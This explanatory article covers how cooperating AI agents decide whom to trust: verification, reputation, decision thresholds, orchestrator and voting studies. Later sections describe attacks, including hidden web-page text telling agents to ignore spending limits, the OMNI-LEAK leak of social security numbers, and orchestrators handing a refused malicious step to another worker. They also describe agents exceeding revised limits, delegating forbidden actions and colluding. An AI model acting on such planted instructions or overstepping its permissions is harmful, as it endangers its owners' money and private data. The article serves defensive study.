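# How AI agents decide which other agents to trust: central authority, shared workspaces, cryptographic verification and reputation

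## What it means for one AI agent to trust another

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. When several agents work together, much of what each one acts on comes from the others, such as search results, code or prices. An agent that trusts another acts on what it receives without redoing the work behind it. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025), which compares the protocols agents use to deal with one another, draws on the philosophy of trust to add that trust is specific to a task and always exposes the trusting agent to some loss. An agent may therefore deserve trust for reporting prices but not for making payments.

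Suppose a café chain's purchasing agent receives a message from another agent saying that a supplier will sell 200 bags of coffee at $12 a bag if the order arrives today. The purchasing agent can place the order and must decide whether to. Something close to this already happens in commerce. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within fixed parameters. For now, humans negotiate for the suppliers.

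### Four questions about one message

The decision about the coffee depends on four questions, and evidence that answers one may not help answer another. The first is who sent the message. The sender could be the supplier's own agent, a colleague agent that read the supplier's website, or a stranger using the supplier's name. The second is whether the message was altered on the way, since any program that relayed it could have changed 21 to 12. The third is whether the message is true, meaning that the supplier will really sell at that price. The fourth is whether the sender is allowed to cause this action, which here means spending the café chain's money.

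A digital signature lets the buyer check where a message came from and whether it was altered. The supplier's software holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key and the exact text of the message to compute a short code, which it attaches to the message. Anyone with the public key can then test whether the holder of the private key made that code for that text. If even one digit of the price has changed, the test fails. The buyer still needs to know that the public key belongs to the supplier. A credential, which is an issuer's signed statement about an agent's identity, owner or permissions, can provide this information. However, anyone who steals the private key can sign messages as the supplier.

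None of this guarantees that the price is correct. Reid and colleagues point out that when a company signs the log of its agents' actions, the signature commits the company to the log's accuracy but does not prove that the actions took place. Checking the software that produced the message has a similar limit for the buyer. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) describes a way to confirm that an agent ran the model, settings and prompt that it declared. The method does not reduce hallucination, which is fluent but false output.

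An honest, correctly signed message can also mislead if the two sides read it differently. Reid and colleagues describe a coffee order with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. Both agents hold an identical record, but the buyer's agent reads it as 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's agent as 18 crates on 3 July.

Permission is a separate matter. Suppose the price is real and the message also asks for an immediate deposit. The sender may have no right to spend the café chain's money, but the purchasing agent does. If it pays merely because another agent asked, it has become what security engineers call a confused deputy. Permissions can also change while agents work. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes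 the deal above the new limit. The usual remedies are to check authority at the time of each action and to give an agent only the permissions its current task needs, a practice called least privilege.

### Four architectures

Under a central authority, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to worker agents and decides which results to accept. The café chain's orchestrator might send one worker to collect prices and another to compare them, and approve orders itself. It controls permissions directly, and it can tell which worker produced each result because it made the assignments, provided that nobody can tamper with the channel. It can judge whether a result is true only as well as its own checks allow, and the whole team then relies on any error it accepts.

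In a shared workspace, agents read and write a common store, called a shared substrate, such as a memory, a file system, a code repository or a message board. A blackboard is a shared substrate designed for coordination, where agents post partial results and use those posted by others. One worker posts the $12 price, and every agent that needs a price uses it. Agents can't answer any of the four questions from the store's contents alone. The store can also keep provenance, a record of who wrote each item and which earlier items it came from, which helps agents check an item's origin and whether it was altered. Having many readers also creates many chances to catch an error, but by then the false price has reached all of them.

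Cryptographic verification attaches the evidence to the message. Besides signatures and credentials, designers use attestation, a signed report from protected hardware stating which program it is running, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without having to reveal its private inputs. These tools are best at showing where a message came from and whether it was altered, and a credential can also carry a permission. They can show that a claim is true only when the claim is about a computation. For example, a proof can establish that $12 is the lowest of forty quotes in a list, but not that the quotes are genuine.

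Reputation is based on past conduct. Agents that have bought from the supplier report how it went, and a registry combines their reports into a reputation score. A high score is evidence that the supplier's claims are true, but not proof, since a supplier with a good record can still send a false price. The score is useful only if the buyer can confirm that the agent now asking for the order is the one that earned it.

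### When acting on a message pays

All of this evidence leaves some doubt, so the purchasing agent needs a rule for how much doubt it can accept. Let p be the probability that the output is right, G the gain from acting on it if it is right and L the loss if it is wrong. Acting without a check beats doing nothing when

p·G > (1 − p)·L, that is, when p > L/(G + L).

The fraction on the right is the trust threshold. If the coffee deal gains 10 when the price is genuine and loses 90 when it is not, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. An agent that is right 80% of the time does not meet it.

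The rule has a long history in economics, and *Contextual Trust* (2023) groups the standard economic accounts of trust as "expected outcome" models. *Socio-inspired ICT* (2013) adds a constant, K, as a margin of caution. In this version, a trusting choice occurs when the value of the good outcome times its probability exceeds the value of the bad outcome times its probability by more than K. Setting K to 5 raises the threshold in the coffee example from 0.9 to 0.95.

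Now add a check that costs c, catches a share s of errors and never rejects a good output. Compared with acting unchecked, it saves L in every case where the output is wrong and the check notices, so it pays when

(1 − p)·s·L > c.

With p = 0.95, s = 0.8 and L = 90, the left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 90 = 3.6. The purchasing agent is above its threshold and would profit on average by ordering without checking the price, but it should still pay up to 3.6 for the check.

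Below the threshold, the alternative to checking is refusing the order rather than accepting it unchecked. At p = 0.85 an unchecked order loses 5 on average. With the same check it gains 5.8 before the cost of the check, so the agent can take a deal it should otherwise decline. These figures generously assume that the check never rejects a good output. If it wrongly rejects one good price in ten, the agent forfeits 0.95 in the first example (0.95 × 0.1 × 10), and the value of the check falls from 3.6 to 2.65.

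In practice, most of the difficulty is in estimating p. Developers build verifier models that score each step of an agent's work, and *E-valuator* (2025) notes that people typically treat these scores as the probability of a correct result. For a score of 0.95, this is justified only if about 95 in 100 outputs with that score are correct. Estimating p is harder still when the sender is dishonest, because p then depends on the stakes. A supplier that has faithfully delivered twenty small orders has more to gain by cheating if the next order is large, so an agent that estimates p from the first twenty will be too confident when L is high.

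The value of s depends on what counts as a check. *VReAct* (2026) sets conditions for the word "verification", including that a component separate from the one that produced the output gives the verdict, and that the controlling software enforces it. A purchasing agent that asks itself whether it is sure fails both conditions, while a small program that fetches the supplier's price list and blocks the order if the figures differ meets them. The value of c includes more than money. In the mathematical model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), the checker and any retry draw on the same budget of generated text as the work itself. Even if it catches a high proportion of errors, a check at a handoff is therefore sure to help only if the checked step, done on a smaller budget, fails no more often than an unchecked step with the whole budget.

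### How corruption gets in

Corruption here means any false, hostile or misleading item that other agents accept as sound, whether it began as an error or an attack. The most common source is honest error. For example, the worker that collected the price misread a table or invented a figure to fill a gap, and the agents downstream had no reason to check it. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. In that study, a flawed first plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

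Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, with no hard boundary between them. The supplier's web page might contain a line in white text on a white background telling any purchasing agent to ignore its limit and order 2,000 bags. The worker that reads the page can follow the instruction or copy it into its report, where the purchasing agent receives it as a message from a trusted agent. Lee and Tiwari, whose 2024 work Reid and colleagues discuss, used the term "prompt infection" for planted text that makes each agent that receives it pass it on.

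On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, 60 of them duplicate posts from a single actor. That figure doesn't measure how many agents obeyed. A separate disclosure found that anyone could edit existing posts on the site without logging in, so someone could add malicious instructions to a post after an agent had read it and found it harmless. Filters that strip out hidden text help somewhat. Reid and colleagues also describe a stronger safeguard, in which an agent with no permission to act reads the untrusted page and passes on a paraphrase.

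A hostile agent needs no trick of this kind, because its operator wants it to deceive. It can quote a price it will not honour or claim to have finished a job it has not. Collusion is harder to see, since each message may be sound by itself. If three suppliers' agents have settled on matching each other's price increases, the café chain can collect three authentic quotes that the suppliers will honour, and find nothing wrong when it compares them. The agents can do this without communicating. Reid and colleagues point to German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often language-model agents would collude in this way.

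Ordinary software can have bugs and receive forged messages, but it can't be persuaded. A conventional ordering program, for example, accepts a price in a fixed format and processes it the same way every time. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, trace how the job of interpreting messages moved over three decades from the agent platform to annotated data and then to the model itself. This made agents far more flexible, but it also made their behaviour depend on wording. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and in a group that training can make them defer to whichever agent sounds most certain. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, adding a single persuasive adversary to a debate among agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Hu and Rong conclude that even an agent with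 an excellent reputation can be manipulated during the task at hand.

Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a message that fools one purchasing agent will probably fool another copy of it, and a second opinion from that copy adds little to p. Kurni (2026) warns in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that even a large majority among agents can reflect a single mistake in the evidence they all used.

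### Six reasons to trust

Hu and Rong sort the reasons one agent might rely on another into six models. Some of the models have unusual names ("brief" means a credential), and the coffee order makes them easier to tell apart.

| Model | What the buyer relies on | How it fails | Nearest architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A certifier's signed statement that the supplier is a licensed dealer | The certifier is careless, or the credential outlives the good conduct | Cryptographic verification |
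| Claim | The supplier's own description of itself and its stock | Nobody has checked the description | Shared workspace, where an entry starts as a bare claim |
| Proof | A signature, an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof | The proof covers the wrong thing, or costs too much to produce | Cryptographic verification |
| Stake | A deposit that the supplier forfeits if it cheats | Cheating earns more than the deposit, or nobody can establish fault | Reputation, loosely |
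| Reputation | Reports from earlier buyers | Reports are false, or the supplier returns under a new name | Reputation |
| Constraint | A cap on what the purchasing agent can spend | The harm fits under the cap, or the agent escapes its limits | Central authority |

The six do not match the four architectures exactly. A shared workspace holds messages but gives no reason to believe them, so it is matched with the weakest of the six. Stake resembles reputation in that both give the supplier something to lose, but a deposit deters cheating only if somebody can show that it happened, so the buyer still needs proof. Constraint differs from the other five because it limits what the purchasing agent can do whether or not the supplier is honest. In the decision rule, it lowers L and leaves p unchanged. An orchestrator can impose such limits on its workers, and a platform can impose them on everyone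 who writes to a shared store.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single trust model is enough, and they recommend matching the evidence to the stakes in four tiers. Asking for a price is harmless, so self-description and any available credentials are enough. A small order that the buyer can cancel calls for a signed statement of intent and narrow permissions. A year's supply would justify proofs or several independent validators, with a deposit scaled to the worst loss. Where lives are at risk, Hu and Rong combine all the mechanisms and add human approval. The tiers apply the trust threshold, since the p that an agent must reach before it acts rises with L. Hu and Rong base their case on a comparison of designs, not on trials with running agents, so the tiers are a reasoned proposal whose costs in practice are still unknown.

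### Three settings

How much of this a designer can use depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

In the simplest setting, one organisation governs all the agents. If the café chain runs both the agent that collected the price and the agent that places the order, it can trust them by provenance, that is, by knowing where each agent came from and how it was set up. All four architectures are available. An orchestrator can command and stop every worker, the company can decide who writes to a shared store, and signatures are easy because the company issues all the keys. Reputation amounts to keeping performance records. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that companies seldom connect agents to one another on purpose, even within one organisation. The exception was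 coding, where commercial products use an orchestrator with workers.

When several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, trust becomes mediated. The café chain and the supplier might both belong to a marketplace. No orchestrator can command both companies' agents, but each company can run one for its own agents, and the marketplace can do part of that job by setting message formats and suspending members. A shared workspace still works if its rules bind everyone who writes to it, as in an open-source repository whose maintainers review each contribution. Signatures matter more than they do within one company, because neither side can inspect the other's logs and a dispute may depend on what each agent said. The marketplace can also run a reputation system, because it can stop a banned member from returning under a new name.

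Open environments have no common authority, and agents there have no basis for trust beyond what they can verify. The $12 offer now comes from an agent that the café chain found on the public internet. A central orchestrator can govern only the chain's own side. Public message boards and tool registries serve as shared workspaces, but an agent has to treat anything it reads there as potentially hostile. That leaves cryptographic verification and reputation, which both lack the infrastructure they need. Standards for signed credentials are mature, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. They also know of no deployed reputation system that both resists Sybil identities (many identities run by one party) and corrects for language models' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism. They advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile.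 An organisation unwilling to depend on immature public infrastructure can restrict its agent to a narrow set of actions in which a false message does little harm.

A company can move from one setting to another without deciding to. For example, a purchasing system built to deal with a human sales representative will be dealing with an unknown agent once the representative starts using one, and the supplier may not mention the change.

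## A central orchestrator compared with other team structures

When one organisation runs all the agents, it can put one of them in charge of deciding which results to accept. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim, Xin Liu and colleagues from Google and several universities, tests whether this makes a team more reliable. The current version covers 260 configurations, each combining one language model, one team structure and one set of test tasks.

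### Five structures and one budget

The baseline was a single agent with up to ten rounds of thinking and tool use per task. In the independent structure, three agents worked in parallel without communicating, and a last step joined their outputs without comparing them or holding a vote. In the centralised structure, an orchestrator divided the task among three workers, read their results and could give them more work, for up to five rounds. In the peer-to-peer structure, three agents debated one another's findings for three rounds. The hybrid structure kept the orchestrator and also let workers exchange some messages directly.

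The tasks came from six benchmarks. Finance Agent covers the work of a junior analyst, Workbench covers office tasks such as email and scheduling, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers are spread over several websites. In PlanCraft, agents craft objects in Minecraft. SWE-bench Verified involves fixing bugs in real software, and Terminal-Bench involves system administration from the command line. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since outperformed all of them.

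Teams normally use far more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than single agents do, so a fair comparison has to hold token use equal. *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurement that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The Google researchers therefore gave every structure the same tools, the same maximum number of total iterations and the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Each member of a team therefore had fewer tokens to reason with than an agent working alone.

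The token budgets were matched only loosely. The researchers report that the single agent and the orchestrated team succeeded almost equally often, but that the single agent achieved about three times as much success per 1,000 tokens. The team must therefore have used more tokens overall, probably because the matched budget left out the messages between agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes a stricter method, which counts every agent's output against one shared budget and stops the run when that budget is used up. Any looseness in the matching favours the teams. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), where the budget for thinking was equal, single agents did better than teams on questions that require several linked facts.

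### Where central coordination gained and lost

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Orchestrated team's success | Relative change | Best team structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | Centralised |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | Peer-to-peer (+9.2%) |
| Workbench | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | Peer-to-peer (+5.6%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | Hybrid (−2.1%) |
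| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | Independent (+1.7%) |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | Hybrid (−39.1%) |

The large gain came on tasks that divide naturally into parts. On a question about a merger, one worker read the news and regulatory material, another read the company's filings, and a third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of turns before it had covered any part in depth.

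PlanCraft shows the opposite. A single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The orchestrator assigned one worker to research the recipe, which is an instant lookup, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third worker did anything necessary. Each crafting step also depends on the one before, so the workers could not usefully work in parallel.

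The study's most robust finding is that teams help less as the single agent gets better, and add little once it succeeds on about 45% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, an orchestrator raised GPT-5 nano's success rate from 5% to 35% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 50%. Each figure comes from only 20 problems and could be off by about 20 points, but the pattern matches the rule for when to add a check, since an agent that succeeds more often (a higher p) leaves fewer errors to catch.

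Studies of later models mostly found the same. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), splitting the work between a planner and an executor helped weaker models modestly, but a single agent was consistently more cost-effective. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compares single-agent and multi-agent setups on eight power systems, using GPT-6.1 Sol. The two setups produced plans of equal cost for five systems, and the multi-agent plans cost slightly more for the other three.

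However, when the Google researchers tried three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus, the orchestrated team beat the single agent with all three. They had also built a formula that picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations they had held back for testing, but it wrongly picked the hybrid for all three new models. A company that changes its model should therefore test its team structure again.

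### What the error factors measure

The study also gives each structure an error-amplification factor. Kim and Liu (2026) describe an earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations, in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. They present the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and report 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. The current version instead defines the factor as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs, so a factor of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

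The researchers measure wrong answers with a separate ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and report values of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The last column here shows the slightly lower values implied by their published average success rates.

| Structure | Average success | Turns per task | Overhead in turns | Extra-work factor | Failures relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
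| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | none | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Peer-to-peer | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

On average, the orchestrated team took almost four times as many turns as one agent and succeeded no more often. It did much better than the independent team, but that team is a weak baseline because its agents don't compare results. The peer team, whose agents check one another without a leader, did about as well as the orchestrated team. Once the researchers accounted for the other features of each structure, the extra-work factor did not significantly predict success.

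The types of error in the logs are better evidence that orchestrators catch mistakes. Single agents lost track of a fact they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, while orchestrated teams did so in 8.3% and peers in 11.2%. Orchestrated teams also contradicted themselves less. But they had a new kind of failure, in which agents misread each other or duplicated assignments. This affected 1.8% of cases under an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid, where workers had to follow both the orchestrator and one another.

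### How an orchestrator stops a mistake and how it spreads one

Suppose the café chain's orchestrator asks one worker for the supplier's current price, a second for what the chain has paid over the past year and a third for delivery charges. The first worker misreads $21 as $12. The orchestrator notices that the chain has been paying about $20, asks the worker to quote the line from the price list, and gets the right figure. It passes $21 to the agent that places orders, which never sees the $12.

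The orchestrator could catch this only because the second worker's figures happened to bear on the first worker's. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that workers under an orchestrator normally do different subtasks, so adding workers does not produce a second copy of any result. The whole is right only if every part is right. If three workers are each right 95% of the time and the orchestrator has nothing to compare their reports with, all three parts are right only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

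If the orchestrator makes the mistake, the workers repeat it. For example, it might write "crate" in the instructions when it should have asked for the price of a bag. All the workers then look up crates, and their reports agree, so comparing them reveals no conflict. The workers can't notice the error either, because they see only their assignments and not the original request. No agent above the orchestrator checks its work. For the same reason, hostile content that takes over an orchestrator can direct the whole team.

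A central orchestrator also has to read everything its agents report. The Google researchers fitted a curve to the number of turns their teams needed, and it rises faster than the number of agents. Extrapolated from small teams, it gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* cites earlier research on question answering, which found that models use material at the beginning and end of a long input better than material in the middle, and that the gap widens as the number of documents grows from 10 to 30. The orchestrator may therefore check a report in the middle of a long input less well than one at the beginning.

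The orchestrator may not need to be the strongest model in the team. In the Google tests on BrowseComp-Plus, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one. With Claude models the scores were 42% and 37%, and with Google and OpenAI models the gaps were in the same direction and the same size or smaller. The differences are small, but they suggest that an orchestrator cannot make up for poor evidence from its workers. The tests didn't measure how much damage a weak orchestrator does when it gives the wrong instructions.

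### Teams with a deliberately faulty member

The Google study counted mistakes that agents made on their own. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) deliberately introduced mistakes into six existing multi-agent systems, two for each of three structures. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchy, a higher agent directs or judges others that also talk among themselves. The tasks were programming, arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two texts was better.

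The researchers made one agent faulty at a time. In some runs, they had a model rewrite the agent's role description so that the agent would make errors that were hard to notice. In others, they intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines with wrong ones. They did not warn the other agents. Average performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchies, 10.5% in the flat teams and 23.7% in the chains. (The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchies under the two methods, and does not explain why these differ from the 5.5% figure.) Performance fell most on programming tasks, presumably because a single wrong line can break a whole program.

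Huang and colleagues credit the higher agent, which sees several answers from agents working on the same subtask. That advantage comes as much from having several agents do the same work as from having a leader. The main tests also made only subordinates faulty. In a smaller programming test, the researchers corrupted agents that assign the work. MetaGPT, a system modelled on a software company, solved 26.8% of problems with a faulty programmer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. Camel, a two-agent team, scored 29.3% when the fault was in the agent doing the work and 25.3% when it was in the agent giving instructions.

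One remedy that worked well combined a separate inspector, which reads and corrects every message, with an instruction to all agents to challenge what they receive. In one chain of three programming agents, the rewritten role description cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together brought it back to 75.0. Inspectors also have limits. In all six systems, a code comment claiming that a bug was fixed could lead agents to dismiss a bug they had already spotted.

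These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now very old, and 2026 work only partly confirms the ranking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports on MAS-FIRE, in which Jia and colleagues injected faults into three kinds of team. Teams that fed results back for correction neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a chain fail. Stronger models were not always more robust, so the weakness of chains does not automatically disappear as models improve.

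*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports the reverse of Huang and colleagues' ranking. When there were faults in the messages between agents, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, chains 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%. The flat team in this experiment had an extra route that carried evidence directly to later agents, while the hierarchy had only one route and no alternative when a fault corrupted it. Most of the flat team's advantage disappeared if the fault occurred before the evidence reached the extra route.

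The two results are consistent if having a second way to get the evidence protects a team. Huang and colleagues' hierarchies had one, because several agents attempted the same subtask, but the hierarchies in *When Messages Go Wrong* did not. An orchestrator that can open the supplier's price list itself is better protected than one that can only read a worker's summary of it.

Even with the second path, many failures went unnoticed. In a matched set of runs from the same experiment, flat teams failed 32.1% of the time and hierarchies 94.7%, but about half of the flat teams' failures were silent, compared with 18% of the hierarchies'. Both structures had roughly 17 silent failures per 100 runs, so the second path mainly removed failures that somebody could have spotted anyway.

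### Voting instead of a central judge

A team can also do without a judge. Several agents answer the same question and the majority wins, so no single agent's mistake decides the outcome. If three voters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

A majority vote among three agents that are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time, provided their errors are independent. If the agents always err together, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

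Between these extremes, the benefit depends on how strongly the errors correlate. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters that a correlated committee is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)·γ),

where n is the number of voters and γ the correlation between any two. As n grows, the value approaches 1/γ. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

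Shared errors can make a large committee less accurate than a single member. Suppose each voter is right 95% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 35% of the time on the rest, which contain a trap, for an overall accuracy of 80%. A majority vote of three is right 81.5% of the time. A very large committee is right only about 75% of the time, because it gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trap questions wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of this general kind to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The fitted model also predicts a level of error that additional voters cannot remove.

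Measured correlations between models' errors are high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against one-third by chance. On a second set with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when wrong. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buyers who pick the best model from each of three vendors may therefore get less diversity than they expect.

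Later measurements found that models' errors overlap to a similar degree, but they don't agree on every cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. By the formula, thirty such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more alike among models of the same family. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

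Unanimity is weaker evidence when agents tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) analyses this problem for panels of models that judge other models' work. Suppose three agents, each right 80% of the time, all say that the $12 coffee offer is genuine, and that genuine and false offers are equally common. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or about 98%, which is above the coffee order's trust threshold of 0.9. If they always err together, the probability is still 80%, the same as for one agent, and the chain should not order.

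The advantage of a central judge over a vote is that it can choose a right answer that only a minority of models gave. On 98.4% of the Colombian questions at least one model had the right answer, so a judge able to recognise it could have beaten both the majority and the best single model. But a judge that relies only on its own knowledge is prone to the same errors as the voters. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that each judge overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overrating was often worst for models from the judge's own company. An orchestrator built on the same model as its workers is likely to have this problem unless it checks their claims against something outside the models, such as a price list or a test that runs the code.

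### What tasks with known answers leave out

All these experiments rely on known correct answers. A deployed purchasing team doesn't have them, so its owner can't directly measure how often the orchestrator is right or how strongly its workers' errors correlate. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error for each pairing of judge and model against verified answers. For the café chain, that means having staff check a sample of real orders by hand, including orders nobody complained about.

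Benchmark scores also count every failure equally. Ordering ten extra bags and paying a fraudster for a year's supply would each count as one failed task, although the loss L is much larger in the second case. Two structures with the same success rate could therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

The faults in the experiments were simpler than those a deployed team may face. Huang and colleagues' faulty agents made errors continually, whereas a dishonest agent might work correctly until it received a large order. Neither Huang and colleagues nor the Google researchers tested web pages or files designed to take control of the orchestrator, or teams whose workers belonged to different companies with conflicting interests.

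The Google researchers also acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out long-running work. In a benchmark, a mistake's effects end with the task, but a deployed orchestrator that accepts a wrong price on Monday may use it for every order that week.

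## When an orchestrator acts on hostile content

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested attempts to take control of a team, which were not among the faults in those experiments. The teams used three frameworks (software kits for building agent teams): AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The teams read outside material that contained hostile text. In the worst outcome, a team ran the attacker's code on the user's computer.

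When the hostile text was on a web page, average success rates ranged from 45% to 64%. Rates for individual combinations of framework and model ranged from 2% to 100%, so a company can't learn much about its own team of agents from a test of someone else's. All four models are now out of date, but later tests have found related weaknesses in current ones.

### From a web page to an action

Suppose the café chain's orchestrator has one worker that reads websites and another that can run programs on the company's computers. An attacker has planted text on a supplier's page. The first worker reads the page while looking for a price and reports in good faith what it found, including the attacker's false claim about what the team needs to do next.

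The orchestrator receives this as a report from a worker it assigned, in the same form as a report about a price. It treats the step as a necessary one that its own worker discovered, and assigns it to the worker that can run programs. The second worker receives an instruction from the one agent that is supposed to instruct it, and carries it out.

Every agent here has done its normal job, but by the last step nothing in the message shows that a stranger wrote it. The orchestrator attributes the attacker's words to a worker, and the second worker attributes them to the orchestrator. *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), from the business software company Red Hat, describes the same weakness in how such systems handle logins. A customer's software proves its identity to the orchestrating platform, and the platform proves its own to a tool. The customer then relies on a tool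 with which it never established trust.

One deceived worker can compromise the whole team through the orchestrator. In a typical design, workers don't know that the others exist, which limits the harm a deceived worker can do alone, but the orchestrator knows about all of them and can direct them.

### The confused deputy

The second worker has become a confused deputy, using its own authority on behalf of a party that has none. The web page's author has no right to run programs on the café chain's computers, but the second worker does, and the orchestrator has the right to tell it to. Ordinary access control doesn't prevent this because it checks whether each agent is entitled to make its request, and every agent in this chain is entitled to.

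In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in a team of agents whose access controls worked as designed. One worker looked up records in a staff database and another sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. The lookup worker could open the private table only when the user had the right to see it. The attacker had no right to see the private table but could add an entry to the public one.

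When an authorised employee later asked a harmless question about a colleague, the lookup worker read the hostile entry and fetched the private numbers. It then told the orchestrator that the team should send them on. The orchestrator instructed the email worker to do so, and the email worker sent the numbers to the attacker.

Naik and colleagues ran this test 3,000 times on each of five models, varying the attack, the question and the size of the database. Only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Some attacks worked even when the attacker didn't know how the database was organised. Nor does an attack of this kind need a high success rate, because the entry stays in the table. If it succeeded only once in 500 questions on average, and each question were an independent chance, the probability of at least one leak in 500 questions would be

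1 − (499/500)^500 ≈ 0.63.

Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to becoming confused deputies, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. They also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent that has it, then delegates the forbidden action to the new agent.

### Why a refusal or a better model may not help

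Triedman and colleagues found that attacks could succeed even when a worker recognised hostile text and refused to act on it. If the worker explains what it declined to do, its explanation still passes the hostile content to the orchestrator. The orchestrator is trying to finish the task, so it may treat the refusal as a failed step and give the work to another worker. That worker never sees the page the text came from, only a short instruction that may look harmless by itself.

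A worker's refusal on safety grounds protects the whole team only if the software that runs the agents halts the task, rather than letting the orchestrator decide what happens next. The drawback is that every mistaken refusal then stops legitimate work.

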